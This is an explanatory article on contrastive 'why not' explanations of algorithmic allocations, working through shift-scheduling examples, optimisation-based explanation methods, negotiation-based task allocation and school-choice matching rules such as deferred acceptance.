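# Contrastive "why not" explanations of algorithmic allocations, and when they raise acceptance

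## What is a contrastive explanation of an allocation?

An allocation is a decision that divides scarce places, tasks or goods among several people. Hospitals assign night shifts, cities assign school places and housemates divide up rooms, often using software. Some people do not get what they asked for, and they tend to ask why. A contrastive explanation tells them why they got this outcome rather than the alternative they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. A descriptive explanation (called "general" in some papers) gives the reasons for the outcome, or its merits, without mentioning the foil. The choice between the two matters most when someone has an unmet preference, meaning that they did not get what they wanted most. Researchers who build contrastive explanations hope that people will accept a disappointing result more readily once they know what was wrong with the alternative.

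A matching is an allocation that pairs people with places or partners, using the preferences or priorities of one or both sides. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes matching theory as a framework for allocating resources efficiently in markets without prices. Kidney exchange is a typical case, since many countries forbid buying and selling organs. The basic model, which goes back to Gale and Shapley, pairs members of one group, such as job seekers, with members of another, such as companies. Because there are no prices, a pupil who misses out on a school lacks the ready explanation that an unsuccessful house buyer usually has, which is that someone else paid more.

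### How an allocation differs from a prediction

Most research on explaining algorithms concerns predictions, such as credit scores, which can be explained using only the applicant's own details, such as income and debts. In an allocation, one person's outcome also depends on what other people want. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two teachers, Alice and Bob, who must each teach four hours on the same day and cannot teach at the same time. Alice prefers to teach between 10am and 2pm and is available from 8am to 2pm. Bob prefers to teach between 10am and 3pm and is available from 9am to 4pm. The algorithm gives Alice 8am to noon and Bob noon to 4pm, so both teach partly outside their preferred hours. No timetable could have avoided this, because they need eight hours between them and there are exactly eight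 hours between Alice's earliest start and Bob's latest finish.

So an outcome can be right for the group and still be bad for the people in it. Kraus and colleagues add that the person affected may not know the system's goal. People broadly agree that a classifier should be accurate, but they don't agree on the goal of a timetable, which might be the greatest total satisfaction, an even spread of bad hours, or something else.

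An explanation of an allocation usually cannot show a disappointed person how to get a different result, because the obstacle is somebody else's claim on the same place. Alice, for example, cannot make Bob available at 8am. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, can sometimes pay off a debt and apply again. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022), a survey of work on explaining collective decisions, holds that explanations cannot offer this kind of remedy when a decision combines several people's preferences. That is a little too strong, because a change in one person's stated preferences can change an allocation.

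### Three workers and three shifts

Suppose three workers each score three shifts by how much they want them, and a program picks the schedule with the highest total score.

| | Morning | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each shift needs one worker, so there are six possible schedules.

| Morning | Evening | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
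| Ben | Ana | Cara | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 |
| Ana | Ben | Cara | 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 |
| Ana | Cara | Ben | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 |
| Ben | Cara | Ana | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 |
| Cara | Ana | Ben | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 |
| Cara | Ben | Ana | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |

The program picks the schedule worth 17. All three workers wanted the morning most, but only Ben gets it. Ana has particular reason to be puzzled, since she scored it higher than Ben did. She asks her manager why she did not get the morning.

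The manager could give the descriptive answer that this schedule has the highest total of all the possible ones. That is true, and it is why the program selected it. But the manager would tell Ben or Cara exactly the same thing, and it doesn't resolve Ana's puzzle.

A contrastive answer would be that if Ana swapped with Ben, she would gain 3 points and he would lose 6. Ana can then see that although she wants the morning slightly more than Ben does, he minds the evening much more than she does. The answer depends on who is asking and about what. If Cara asked why she did not get the morning, the manager would answer that if she swapped with Ben, she would gain 2 points and he would lose 7.

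The manager could also give a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the person's inputs that would have produced the foil. Ana would have got the morning if she had scored the evening below 3. The best schedule with Ana in the morning is worth 14 points. The chosen schedule is worth 11 points from Ben and Cara plus Ana's evening score, so a score below 3 would have brought its total below 14. Scoring the morning above 12 would also have worked, but that is impossible if the scale stops at 10.

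Ana does like the evening fairly well, so the counterfactual answer in effect tells her how to gain by lying. If next week she writes 2 where she means 6, she gets the morning, Ben drops to a shift he scores at 2 or 1, and the total by everyone's honest scores falls from 17 to 14. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when, as Suryanarayana and colleagues put it in their survey, every participant does best by reporting her true preferences. Adding up scores does not meet this condition. Under a rule that did, no change to Ana's own report could get her anything she truly preferred, so a counterfactual answer about her report would be no use to her.

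The contrastive and counterfactual answers are easy to confuse because both involve something that did not happen. The contrastive answer considers a different schedule under the same scores, while the counterfactual answer changes the scores and works out the schedule that results. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, prefer contrastive explanations partly because they do not recommend any action and so cannot recommend an impossible one. In one of their test problems, planning delivery routes, a counterfactual explanation would recommend changing the distance between two points on the map.

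The manager might also give a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no reason. Zehtabi and colleagues use one, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", as their baseline, so that they can separate the benefit of the reasons in an explanation from the benefit of merely hearing a reply.

### "Why this rather than that?"

The idea of contrastive explanation comes from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton notes that the same event seems to need different explanations for different people. A peasant explains a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store food. Lipton argues that they are asking different questions. The drought explains why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why there is famine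 in India rather than in other countries.

On Lipton's account, a good answer to "why this rather than that?" cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His example is the philosopher David Lewis's choice to go to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford did not also invite him. In the shift example, "Ben wanted the morning very much" fails this test, because Ana wanted the morning even more. A good answer cites the difference in their scores for the evening, which are 6 for Ana and 2 for Ben.

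Lipton admits that the account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients. He adds that it is vague to ask what else would have been different if an event had not occurred. Allocations have a milder form of this problem. Ana does not have the morning in the real schedule, but the program can construct a schedule in which she does and score it. It can construct two, both worth 14, one in which Ben takes the evening and one in which Cara takes the evening and Ben the night. Ana's foil fits both, so whoever designs the explanation has to choose which to compare with the real schedule. The swap with Ben is the natural choice here because it leaves Cara where she is.

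Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued for bringing this work into computing. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and argued that people hardly ever want the complete causes of an event. They want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't name that alternative, called the foil. Miller gives two practical reasons for explaining the contrast. The foil shows which part of the decision the person does not understand, and the answer can be much shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs, whereas a full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the missing stinger.

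Miller also complains that much existing work answers a contrastive question with two complete explanations, which leaves the person to find the difference. A manager who gave Ana the full breakdown of both schedules would make this mistake.

People often ask "why?" without naming a foil, so the program has to guess it. This difficulty worries Miller, but it is smaller for allocations than for most systems. A scheduling program already has Ana's scores on file, so it can make a decent guess that she is asking about the morning. It can still guess wrong, because the kinds of contrast Miller lists include contrasts between two people and between two times. Ana may want to know why Ben has the morning and she does not, or why she has lost a shift that she had last week. The swap answers her complaint about Ben reasonably well, but it doesn't address the one about last week.

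Shan reports in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that some philosophers think all scientific explanations are contrastive and others think none are. The dispute matters little here, since a person who asks "why not the morning?" has already named a foil. A more serious limit is that Miller's argument is mainly about what helps people understand a decision. Ana might understand her allocation perfectly and still object to it. She might deny that her points and Ben's measure the same thing, or that the program ought to maximise the total.

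The manager could try to answer that last objection by pointing out that the swap would also be worse for the worst-placed worker, whose score would fall from 3 to 2. This is true and may well persuade Ana, but it is not why the program chose the schedule. Miller reserves the word "justification" for this kind of defence, which shows that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Usage varies, though. In their survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues count an appeal to social norms such as fairness as a justification, and they note that designers often base the rules for collective decisions on those norms.

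### What an explanation might change

After Ana hears the contrastive answer, an experimenter could measure several things to find out whether it worked. Acceptance is her agreement that the outcome is legitimate, or her willingness to go along with it. Outcome satisfaction is how content she is with the allocation. Explanation satisfaction is how good she finds the explanation, whatever she thinks of the allocation. Perceived fairness is whether she thinks the outcome, or the process that produced it, treats everyone properly.

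Ana's feelings about the evening shift, her acceptance of it, and her opinion of the explanation can easily differ. She may be as unhappy about the shift as before but accept it because she sees that Ben would have been far worse off. Or she may find the explanation very clear, conclude from it that Ben has exaggerated his dislike of evenings, and lodge a complaint. An experimenter who asked her only about the explanation would record a success in both cases.

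The studies measure different things. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) reports a voting experiment in which participants rated their satisfaction with the result and their acceptance of it separately, each from 1 to 5, and could name another candidate who they thought should have won. Zehtabi and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the solution, the desire to complain, and satisfaction with the explanation. The desire to complain is probably the closest of these three to acceptance, though people can keep quiet about an outcome they think illegitimate.

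Perceived fairness differs from fairness in the economist's sense. In their survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues describe three housemates with three rooms and a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One solution charges the first housemate the whole $3 and lets the others live for free. Hardly anyone would call this fair, but it is envy-free, which means that nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's price. The first housemate doesn't envy the others because he or she has no use for the free rooms.

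People also mix fairness with their own interests when they fill in a questionnaire. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) examines participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. It separates ratings based on how well a participant liked the chosen projects from ratings based on properties of the whole outcome, such as an even split between districts. But under the "greedy" rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, participants tended to rate an outcome as fairer when it served them better. A low fairness rating from someone with an unmet preference may therefore partly reflect disappointment.

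## How does a system work out why the alternative was not chosen?

A program that can find the best schedule for Ana, Ben and Cara can also find the best schedule in which Ana works the morning, by adding one rule. The difference between the two schedules' total scores shows how much granting Ana's wish would lower the total, and comparing each person's result shows who would be worse off. Many methods for computing contrastive explanations are variations on this comparison.

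### Solving the problem twice

Zehtabi and colleagues' version, CMAoE, works on any allocation that a designer can write as a mixed-integer program, which has unknown numbers (some of which must be whole), rules the numbers must obey, and a formula to maximise or minimise. The shift example has nine unknowns, one for each pairing of a worker with a shift. An unknown equals 1 if the worker gets that shift and 0 otherwise. The rules require exactly one worker for each shift and forbid anyone from working two shifts, and the formula adds up the scores.

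CMAoE has four steps:

1. The program solves the original problem. Ben gets the morning, Ana the evening and Cara the night, for a total of 17.
2. It turns the person's question into a rule. "Why didn't I get the morning?" becomes the requirement that the unknown for Ana and the morning equals 1.
3. It solves the problem again with this rule, and with a penalty for every unknown that differs from the first solution.
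4. It lists the differences between the two solutions, person by person.

In step 3 the program minimises αf(x′) + βz(S), where x′ is the new solution and f(x′) is its score on the original formula, where lower is better. The term z(S) counts the unknowns that have changed from the first solution, S. The weights α and β set how much quality matters relative to staying close to S. When a higher score is better, as with the shifts, the program maximises αf(x′) − βz(S) instead.

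Zehtabi and colleagues added the penalty because a second solution that looks nothing like the first makes for a long explanation and may not seem realistic. It also chooses between the two schedules worth 14 that put Ana in the morning:

| Evening | Night | Total | Who moves | Unknowns that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Cara | 14 | Ana and Ben | 4 |
| Cara | Ben | 14 | Ana, Ben and Cara | 6 |

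Without a penalty, the program might return either schedule. With weights of α = 100 and β = 1, the swap between Ana and Ben scores 1,400 − 4 = 1,396 and the three-way rotation scores 1,400 − 6 = 1,394, so the program returns the swap. Because the two schedules tie on quality, any positive penalty would give the same result.

Step 4 can produce an abstract or a full explanation. An abstract explanation gives only the difference in quality, which for Ana is a loss of 3 points. A full explanation lists the shifts Ana and Ben would exchange, with their scores for each. It leaves out Cara because nothing changes for her.

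In a larger example from the materials for Zehtabi and colleagues' user study, seven people share a storeroom with 55 units of space. Tal asks why the program left out Tal's bed, which takes up 25 units and which Tal scores at 4. The abstract explanation was only that total utility would decrease. The full explanation included the size of the decrease, 13, and a table. Making room for the bed would remove seven items belonging to five people, with a combined score of 17. Two of those items are Tal's own computer and fan, so even Tal would gain only 2 points from the bed.

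### The best alternative or the nearest one

Zehtabi and colleagues tried two settings of the weights. The "quality first" setting makes α much larger than β, so the program finds the best solution that grants the wish and uses the number of changes only to break ties. The "fewest changes first" setting reverses these priorities.

Both settings give Ana the same answer, but their answers would differ if Ben had scored the evening at 1 instead of 2. The original schedule would still have the highest total, 17, and the rotation in which all three workers move would still total 14, but the swap would now total 13. Under quality first, Ana would hear about the rotation, in which she gains 3 points, Cara gains 1, Ben loses 7, and the total falls by 3. Under fewest changes first, she would hear about the swap, in which she gains 3, Ben loses 7, and the total falls by 4.

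The swap is easier to follow, but it overstates how much the team would lose by granting Ana's wish. A manager who told her that the team must lose 4 points if she gets the morning would be wrong, and Ana could prove it by finding the rotation. Only quality first guarantees that the reported loss is the smallest possible, which matters a good deal if the explanation is meant to persuade her that the loss is unavoidable.

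Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on four kinds of problem: filling a shared storeroom, allocating tasks, seating wedding guests and routing delivery vehicles. For each kind they generated ten random problems and asked ten questions about each, always about something the solution had left out. The two settings gave the same quality and the same number of changes in 67 of the 100 storeroom questions, 39 of the seating questions, 30 of the task questions and 9 of the routing questions. Even when results that differ by less than 30% are counted as alike, the total is only 189 out of 400. These counts do not support the paper's conclusion that the settings make no big difference in most cases.

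The user studies put quality first, which is more honest but can be wordy. In the plots for wedding parties of only eight guests, a single explanation can contain about 30 changes. Most people won't want to read that many, so a designer might reasonably show the total loss from the best alternative and keep the details for people who ask.

Speed is less of a problem. For seating and routing, finding the explanation was notably quicker than finding the original solution, because the extra rule leaves fewer possibilities to search. It was slower for storerooms and tasks, where the original problem is simple and the extra unknowns that track changes add a lot to it. The difference was usually less than a factor of ten and did not grow with the size of the problem. So an organisation that can compute its rota in a minute can probably explain it within ten, though it has to run the solver again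 for each new question.

### When the wish is impossible

Zehtabi and colleagues assume that at least one solution satisfies the wish, but often none does. Suppose Ben's contract guarantees him a shift and allows him to work only mornings. Then no schedule has Ana in the morning, so the program has no second solution to compare with the first.

Ana now needs to know which rules conflict with her wish. There are three: the morning has room for one worker, Ben must have a shift, and Ben can work only mornings. These rules and Ana's wish cannot all be met together, but any three of the four can. Mathematicians call a set like this an irreducible infeasible subsystem. It is a good basis for an explanation because it contains nothing irrelevant.

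In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) uses these sets to tell satellite operators why a scheduler rejected their order for an image. The program first forces the order into the schedule. If no schedule can include it, the program removes the rules one at a time and checks after each removal whether a schedule now exists. It puts a rule back if removing it made a schedule possible, and otherwise leaves it out because the contradiction does not depend on it. The rules that remain at the end form a minimal contradiction. If a schedule can include the order, the program tells the operator which other orders it would displace and how much value the schedule would lose, much as in CMAoE.

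This checking takes longer when there are more orders. In a test with ten orders, Khan's program produced seven explanations of impossible orders in 0.44 seconds. With 200 orders, one explanation took 11.3 seconds and the full batch took 14 minutes.

Inspecting the finished schedule for an obstacle would be quicker, but it can identify the wrong one. In Khan's ten-order test, two of the satellites could never send data to the only ground station, and the third did not have enough free storage. For three of the orders, either kind of satellite could have taken the picture, so a full explanation needed both the missing ground link and the lack of storage. A simple explainer that inspected the schedule mentioned only the missing link. In two of the other four impossible cases, it gave the missing link as the reason when storage alone was decisive, which might have led an operator to pay for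 an extra ground contact that would have changed nothing. Khan designed the test to include such cases, and the simple explainer looked at only one possible time slot per order, so these results don't show typical error rates, though similar mistakes are easy to imagine in a staff rota.

A minimal contradiction gives only one reason why a wish is impossible, when there may be several. If Ana also lacked the training for morning work, renegotiating Ben's contract would not help her. In Khan's test, fixing the cited obstacles made all seven rejected orders possible, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

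Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give a good example of a contradiction that a person would struggle to find unaided. A student on a six-semester degree asks why the planner did not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The student must take it before either of two follow-up courses, which run only in spring, so the earliest follow-up would be in semester 6. A compulsory operating systems course requires one of those follow-ups and runs only in autumn, so the student would have to take it in semester 7, after the degree ends. The contradiction involves eight rules in addition to the student's request.

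A bare list of eight rules is hard to read, so Lera-Leri and colleagues have the program link any two rules that involve the same unknown and attach a stock sentence to each rule. They call the result a graph of reasons. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) presented the graph itself as the explanation. In the 2026 version, a language model turns the graph into prose. The model's explanations included more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors with the graph than without it. A language model working alone may tell people that an alternative is impossible when it isn't.

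### When the wish is possible but worse, or costs nothing

Lera-Leri and colleagues use one test to sort wishes into impossible, possible but worse, and possible without loss. They add the wish as a rule, along with a rule that the new solution must be at least as good as the original. If a solution exists, the wish is possible without loss. If none exists, the program extracts a minimal set of contradictory rules. They classify the wish as possible but worse if that set includes the "at least as good" rule, and as impossible if it doesn't.

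This test can give a misleading reason. Suppose again that Ana is not qualified for mornings. Her wish contradicts the rule on qualifications. Under the ordinary rules for filling shifts, it also contradicts the requirement that the total be at least 17, because no schedule with Ana in the morning scores above 14. A solver may return either contradiction. If it returns the second, Ana will hear that her wish would be worse for the team, when the rules forbid it, and she may waste time arguing about the scores. Khan's procedure avoids this by first checking whether the wish is possible.

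When a wish is possible but would lead to a worse solution, Lera-Leri and colleagues explain which rules prevent an equally good one. They do not calculate how much worse it would be, because they hold that numerical comparisons do not belong in explanations. Ana would learn that no schedule with her in the morning is as good, but not that the gap is 3 points or that Ben would lose 6. That seems a real loss in an allocation, where the strongest reason against a wish is often its effect on one other person.

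Any contrastive explanation is awkward when granting the wish would not lower total utility, because nothing was wrong with the alternative. If Ana had scored the evening at 3 instead of 6, the original schedule and the swap would both total 14, and the program would have chosen between them arbitrarily. From a full CMAoE explanation, she would correctly learn that Ben would lose 6 points in the swap, but she would gain 6, so Ben's loss is no reason to prefer the original. The stock abstract explanation that total utility would decrease would be false. An honest manager would tell Ana that it could have gone either way, and perhaps toss a coin or give her the next free morning.

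### Simulating a negotiation

All these answers are based on the team's total or on fixed rules, and Ana may not care about the total. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’*, instead base the explanation on what her colleagues would agree to. Their allocator, AITA, divides tasks among people who would each rather do less. Each task has a cost for each person, and each possible division of the work has a separate cost for the team.

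AITA simulates a negotiation. The allocator makes the first offer, and then the people take turns in a fixed order, each proposing the division that suits them best among those nobody has proposed yet. This continues until everyone accepts an offer, with costs rising a little each round to reflect the delay.

AITA finds the outcome of this negotiation by backward induction. It starts with the last possible offer, which is what everyone would be left with if they refused everything else. It then works out who would refuse the offer before that in order to get the last one, and so on back to the start. The offer that survives is the allocation. Game theorists call the resulting set of choices a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no one could do better by choosing differently at any point in the negotiation while the others kept to their plans.

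Zahedi and colleagues argue that nobody would object if everyone knew all the costs and could reason this far ahead. But people know only their own costs and guess at those of their coworkers. They also can't consider every possible division, and Zahedi and colleagues assume in their experiments that people think only of divisions that move a single task. A person who underestimates how much coworkers dislike a task will imagine that they would agree to take it, and this imagined agreement is the person's foil.

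AITA answers by starting the negotiation from the foil, this time with the true costs. In the paper's example, two people share five tasks. AITA gives tasks 1, 3 and 4 to the first person and tasks 2 and 5 to the second, who thinks task 5 alone is a fair share. AITA replies that someone would refuse this proposal. AITA would then offer a division in which the second person does tasks 4 and 5, someone would refuse that too, and the first person would propose that the second do tasks 2, 4 and 5. Everyone would have to accept this last division, which is worse for the second person than the original. The explanation is just this one path through the tree of possible negotiations.

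Such paths can be fairly short. In simulations with two people and five projects, the longest explanation had 8 steps out of a possible 31. Zahedi and colleagues expected explanations to get longer as people's guesses about each other got worse, but random errors had no such effect. Only underestimates of colleagues' costs made explanations longer, because people who overestimate those costs expect a refusal and so have no foil to raise. However, the tree grows very quickly. Two people and five tasks allow 32 divisions, and ten people and ten tasks allow ten billion, so large teams need an approximate version.

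### Does AITA's guarantee hold?

An earlier version of the work, *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020), called AITA's allocations "fair" and described the explanation as a certificate that guarantees fairness. "Fair" meant that everyone would accept the allocation after negotiating, and a footnote specifies that this refers to what a person regards as fair to himself or herself, not fairness across the group. This sense is narrow, since an allocation can qualify because one person has a weak bargaining position and would be foolish to hold out. The 2024 version replaces "fair" with "explicable", which is an improvement, although its user study still asked participants whether the allocation seemed fair.

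Both versions also state that AITA can always refute a foil, by showing that it would lead to an allocation no better for the person who raised it. This is false, as a very small case shows. Dina and Eli have a short task, which would cost either of them 1, and a long task, which would cost either of them 2. The team does best if Dina takes the short task and Eli the long one. If everyone refused everything, the offers would come in this order:

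| Who offers | Dina does | Eli does | Cost to Dina | Cost to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITA | short | long | 1 | 2 |
| Dina | nothing | both | 0 | 3 |
| Eli | both | nothing | 3 | 0 |
| AITA | long | short | 2 | 1 |

Work backwards from the last row. Dina would refuse to do both tasks, since waiting would leave her with only the long one. Eli would refuse to do both, since waiting would leave him with only the short one. For the same reason Eli would refuse the long task in AITA's opening offer. So AITA allocates the long task to Dina and the short one to Eli, which is the reverse of what the team needed. (A small cost of delay makes no difference.)

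Dina objects that she should have the short task and Eli the long one. She might well expect Eli to agree if she wrongly believes that he finds the two tasks equally tiring. Under the definition in both papers, AITA must start a negotiation from Dina's proposal and leave out the original allocation. That leaves only the two divisions in which one person does everything. If Eli refuses the long task, he will propose that Dina do both, she will refuse, and he will end up doing both. He is therefore better off accepting Dina's foil. Because it lowers her cost from 2 to 1, AITA cannot refute it.

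The claim still fails if people are limited to foils that move a single task. If Dina asks for Eli to do both tasks, the negotiation ends with her doing the short one, which is still better for her than what she got. The proof does not account for how what people will accept depends on what they can get by refusing. Eli held out for the short task in the original negotiation, but he can't do that once AITA has left out the allocation that gives him only that task.

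A designer should therefore have the program check each refutation before showing it. If the check fails, Dina's objection is a good one, and someone should probably review the allocation. This doesn't mean that AITA's explanations usually fail. In the user studies, participants who raised a foil received an explanation and generally found it understandable.

### Explaining without a central program

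CMAoE and AITA both rely on a central program that has everyone's preferences. A distributed constraint optimisation problem has no such program. Each participant's software controls that participant's choices, has access to the costs of the constraints that involve them, and exchanges messages with the other participants' software to find a combination of choices with a low total cost. For example, Ana, Ben and Cara might each have an app that arranges shifts in this way.

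Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, define a contrastive query as a question about why one or more named participants have their present choices and not certain others. The software then requests the relevant constraint costs from the other participants and compares the two cases. An explanation is valid if the alternative costs at least as much as the actual solution. Ties therefore count as valid, so a person whose requested alternative would add no cost can receive a "valid" explanation that contains no reason to prefer the actual outcome.

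Anyone the query does not name stays where they are. The comparison therefore takes little computation, but the person asking has to do more work. If Ana asks only about moving herself to the morning, Ben stays there too, and the answer is that the morning is full, which she already knew. To get a useful answer, she must ask about a specific swap, such as herself in the morning and Ben in the evening, whereas CMAoE finds the swap for her.

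Large distributed problems are hard to solve perfectly, so Rachmut and colleagues also ask when a valid explanation exists for an imperfect solution. Their answer is that a k-optimal solution has a valid explanation for every query about k or fewer participants. A solution is k-optimal if no group of k or fewer participants could improve the total by changing their choices while the rest keep theirs.

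The shift example shows what can happen beyond that limit. Suppose the three apps settle on Ana in the morning, Cara in the evening and Ben at night, for a total of 14. The three possible swaps between two workers give totals of 14, 13 and 12, so none is an improvement, and any question about one or two workers has a valid explanation. But if Ben asks why he doesn't have the morning, with Ana in the evening and Cara at night, he has found the schedule worth 17. No valid explanation exists, because this schedule is better than the one the apps chose. The failure to explain is useful because Ben learns that his schedule is better and can ask the others to adopt it.

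### What each method needs to know and gives away

| Method | What the system must know | What the person asking learns about others |
|---|---|---|
| CMAoE (Zehtabi and colleagues) | everyone's scores and all the rules | abstract: that the total would fall; full: who would gain or lose, and how much |
| Satellite scheduling (Khan) | the value of every order and all the rules | which orders would drop out and the total loss, or which rules clash |
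| Graph of reasons (Lera-Leri and colleagues) | the formula and all the rules | which rules clash, without figures |
| AITA (Zahedi and colleagues) | everyone's costs, the team's costs and the order of offers | which offers would meet with a refusal |
| Distributed query (Rachmut and colleagues) | each participant's own costs, and others' on request | the costs of the constraints in the comparison |

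More specific answers reveal more about other people's preferences. Participants who played Tal saw only Tal's own scores at first, but the full explanation revealed that Gefen scores a chair at 4 and Dagan scores a lamp at 1. This is harmless for furniture, but the same kind of table in a hospital could show that a colleague would lose a great deal by working Fridays, and others might guess why. AITA reveals less, though Ana could still infer something from a refusal. Disclosure is a particular problem for the distributed method, because one of its attractions is that people can keep most of their preferences private, and every question reduces that privacy.

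All these methods also assume that people's stated preferences are accurate. In the full explanation, Ben would lose 6 points, but that is true only if the evening is really worth 2 to him. Ana can also see from it that Ben kept the morning because he gave his second choice a low score and she gave hers a fairly high one. Although the explanation recommends no action, she could work out that she should score the evening lower next week.

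## What "why not" answer can a matching rule give?

Many school districts assign places by a rule called deferred acceptance, under which someone like Ana would gain nothing by misstating her preferences. These districts can usually answer "why not that school?" with two numbers, whereas the optimisation methods have to build a second solution to compare with the first.

### How deferred acceptance assigns places

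Gale and Shapley published the rule in 1962, and according to *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) it has become the leading centralised way of placing students in many countries. Each student submits a ranked list of schools. Each school has a priority order over students, which may come from exam scores or from policies such as favouring those who live nearby. The program then works in rounds:

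1. Every student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on her list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the best of them all, and rejects the rest.
3. The program repeats step 2 until no school rejects anyone. Only then do the provisional places become final.

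Suppose three schools have one place each and three students apply.

| | Ranking | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A, B, C | 70 | 85 |
| Student 2 | A, C, B | 90 | 60 |
| Student 3 | B, A, C | 80 | 75 |

Scores at C don't matter, because only one student ever applies there.

| Round | Who applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | A holds 2 and rejects 1; B holds 3 |
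| 2 | 1 to B | B takes 1 and rejects 3 |
| 3 | 3 to A | A keeps 2 and rejects 3 |
| 4 | 3 to C | C takes 3 |

Student 2 gets A, student 1 gets B and student 3 gets C.

This result is stable, which means that no student prefers a school that has an empty place or that admitted someone with lower priority, and nobody would rather have no place at all. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching for the lists that students submit.

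### Why stability gives a simple answer

A full school's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admitted. If student 3 asks why she did not get B, the district can tell her that B's cutoff was 85 and her score there was 75. If she asks about A, it can tell her that the cutoff was 90 and her score there was 80.

These answers pass Lipton's test for good contrastive explanations, because they cite a difference between student 3 and the students who got the places. They also reveal fairly little about other students. In a school with 200 places, the cutoff reveals one score, but no name and nothing about how anyone ranked the schools. Every student in a stable matching can be given this kind of answer. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) notes that a matching is stable exactly when every student gets her favourite school among those whose cutoffs she meets.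 Reserved places complicate this slightly, since a school then has a separate cutoff for each kind of place.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof (incentive-compatible) for students, so student 3 could not have got into A or B by submitting a different list. That guarantee weakens if the district limits the length of lists. A student who can list only three schools may be better off leaving out one that is unlikely to admit her, and may then be told that she missed that school because she didn't list it.

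The comparison with the cutoff also leaves a lot out. Student 3 held B for a round and lost it only because A had turned student 1 away in favor of student 2. So B's cutoff of 85 depends on a student who never applied to B. Student 3 probably doesn't need to hear this, but she may well want to know why student 1 has 85 points, and a cutoff doesn't show whether the priorities are reasonable.

### When the true answer exposes the rule

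Immediate acceptance, often called the Boston rule because Boston's public schools used it until 2005, differs only in that a school's acceptances are final as soon as it makes them. With the same three students, A takes student 2 and B takes student 3 in the first round. Student 1 then applies to B, finds it full, and ends up at C.

Student 1 has 85 points at B, and the student who got the place has 75. If the district sent her only the cutoff, she would reasonably conclude that somebody had made a mistake. The true answer is that B filled its place with a student who ranked it first, while she ranked it second. B compared points only among students who applied in the same round. She can also work out that she would have got B if she had ranked it first instead of reporting her true preferences.

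A descriptive answer could make the same result look good, because immediate acceptance gave two of the three students their first choice and deferred acceptance gave only one. That is a real merit, but it wouldn't explain to student 1 why her higher score did not help her at B.

Economists have tended to assume that she would reject the rule once she understood it, but it can be defended on the grounds that a student who puts B first shows that she wants it more than one who puts it second. In *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, Hermstrüwer (2019) tested how fair people find the two rules. The 235 participants applied for university places in groups of five and earned more for a better place. Some learned how their rule worked, some received only advice on how to rank the universities under it, and some received both. They rated the fairness of the outcome from 1 to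 7.

Among participants who learned only how their rule worked, ratings did not differ significantly between the rules. Participants under immediate acceptance who received advice, with or without the rules, gave higher ratings than those who had deferred acceptance and no advice. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of immediate acceptance, because it changes both the rule and the advice. Among people who received only advice, the estimated gap between the two rules is 0.20 on the statistical model's scale, less than half the reported effect of 0.45. The gap is 0.48 among those who received both, so the evidence for the result is stronger in that group. The ratings also combine winners and losers, and nobody was told that a place went to someone with lower priority. They are a good reason not to assume that student 1 would object, but they don't show that she wouldn't.

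### When students trade their priorities

Top trading cycles treats a high priority as something a student can exchange. Each school offers a place to its highest-priority remaining student, and each student with an offer picks the school she likes best among those with places left. Where the offers and choices form a loop, the students in it swap offers and take the places they picked. This repeats with the remaining students.

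With the scores above, this rule gives the same result as deferred acceptance. But suppose students 2 and 3 swapped scores at A, so that student 2 had 80 and student 3 had 90. Now A offers its place to student 3, who wants B, and B offers its place to student 1, who wants A, so students 1 and 3 trade. Student 2 gets C, although she wanted A and had 80 points there against student 1's 70.

On these changed scores, deferred acceptance would give A to student 3, B to student 1 and C to student 2. Students 1 and 3 would each get their second choice and would both prefer to swap. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because it would put student 1 in A, where student 2 has higher priority, even though student 2 doesn't get into A either way. Top trading cycles leaves no such mutually beneficial swaps, but it can give a school seat to one student when another with higher priority there wanted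 it and was turned away.

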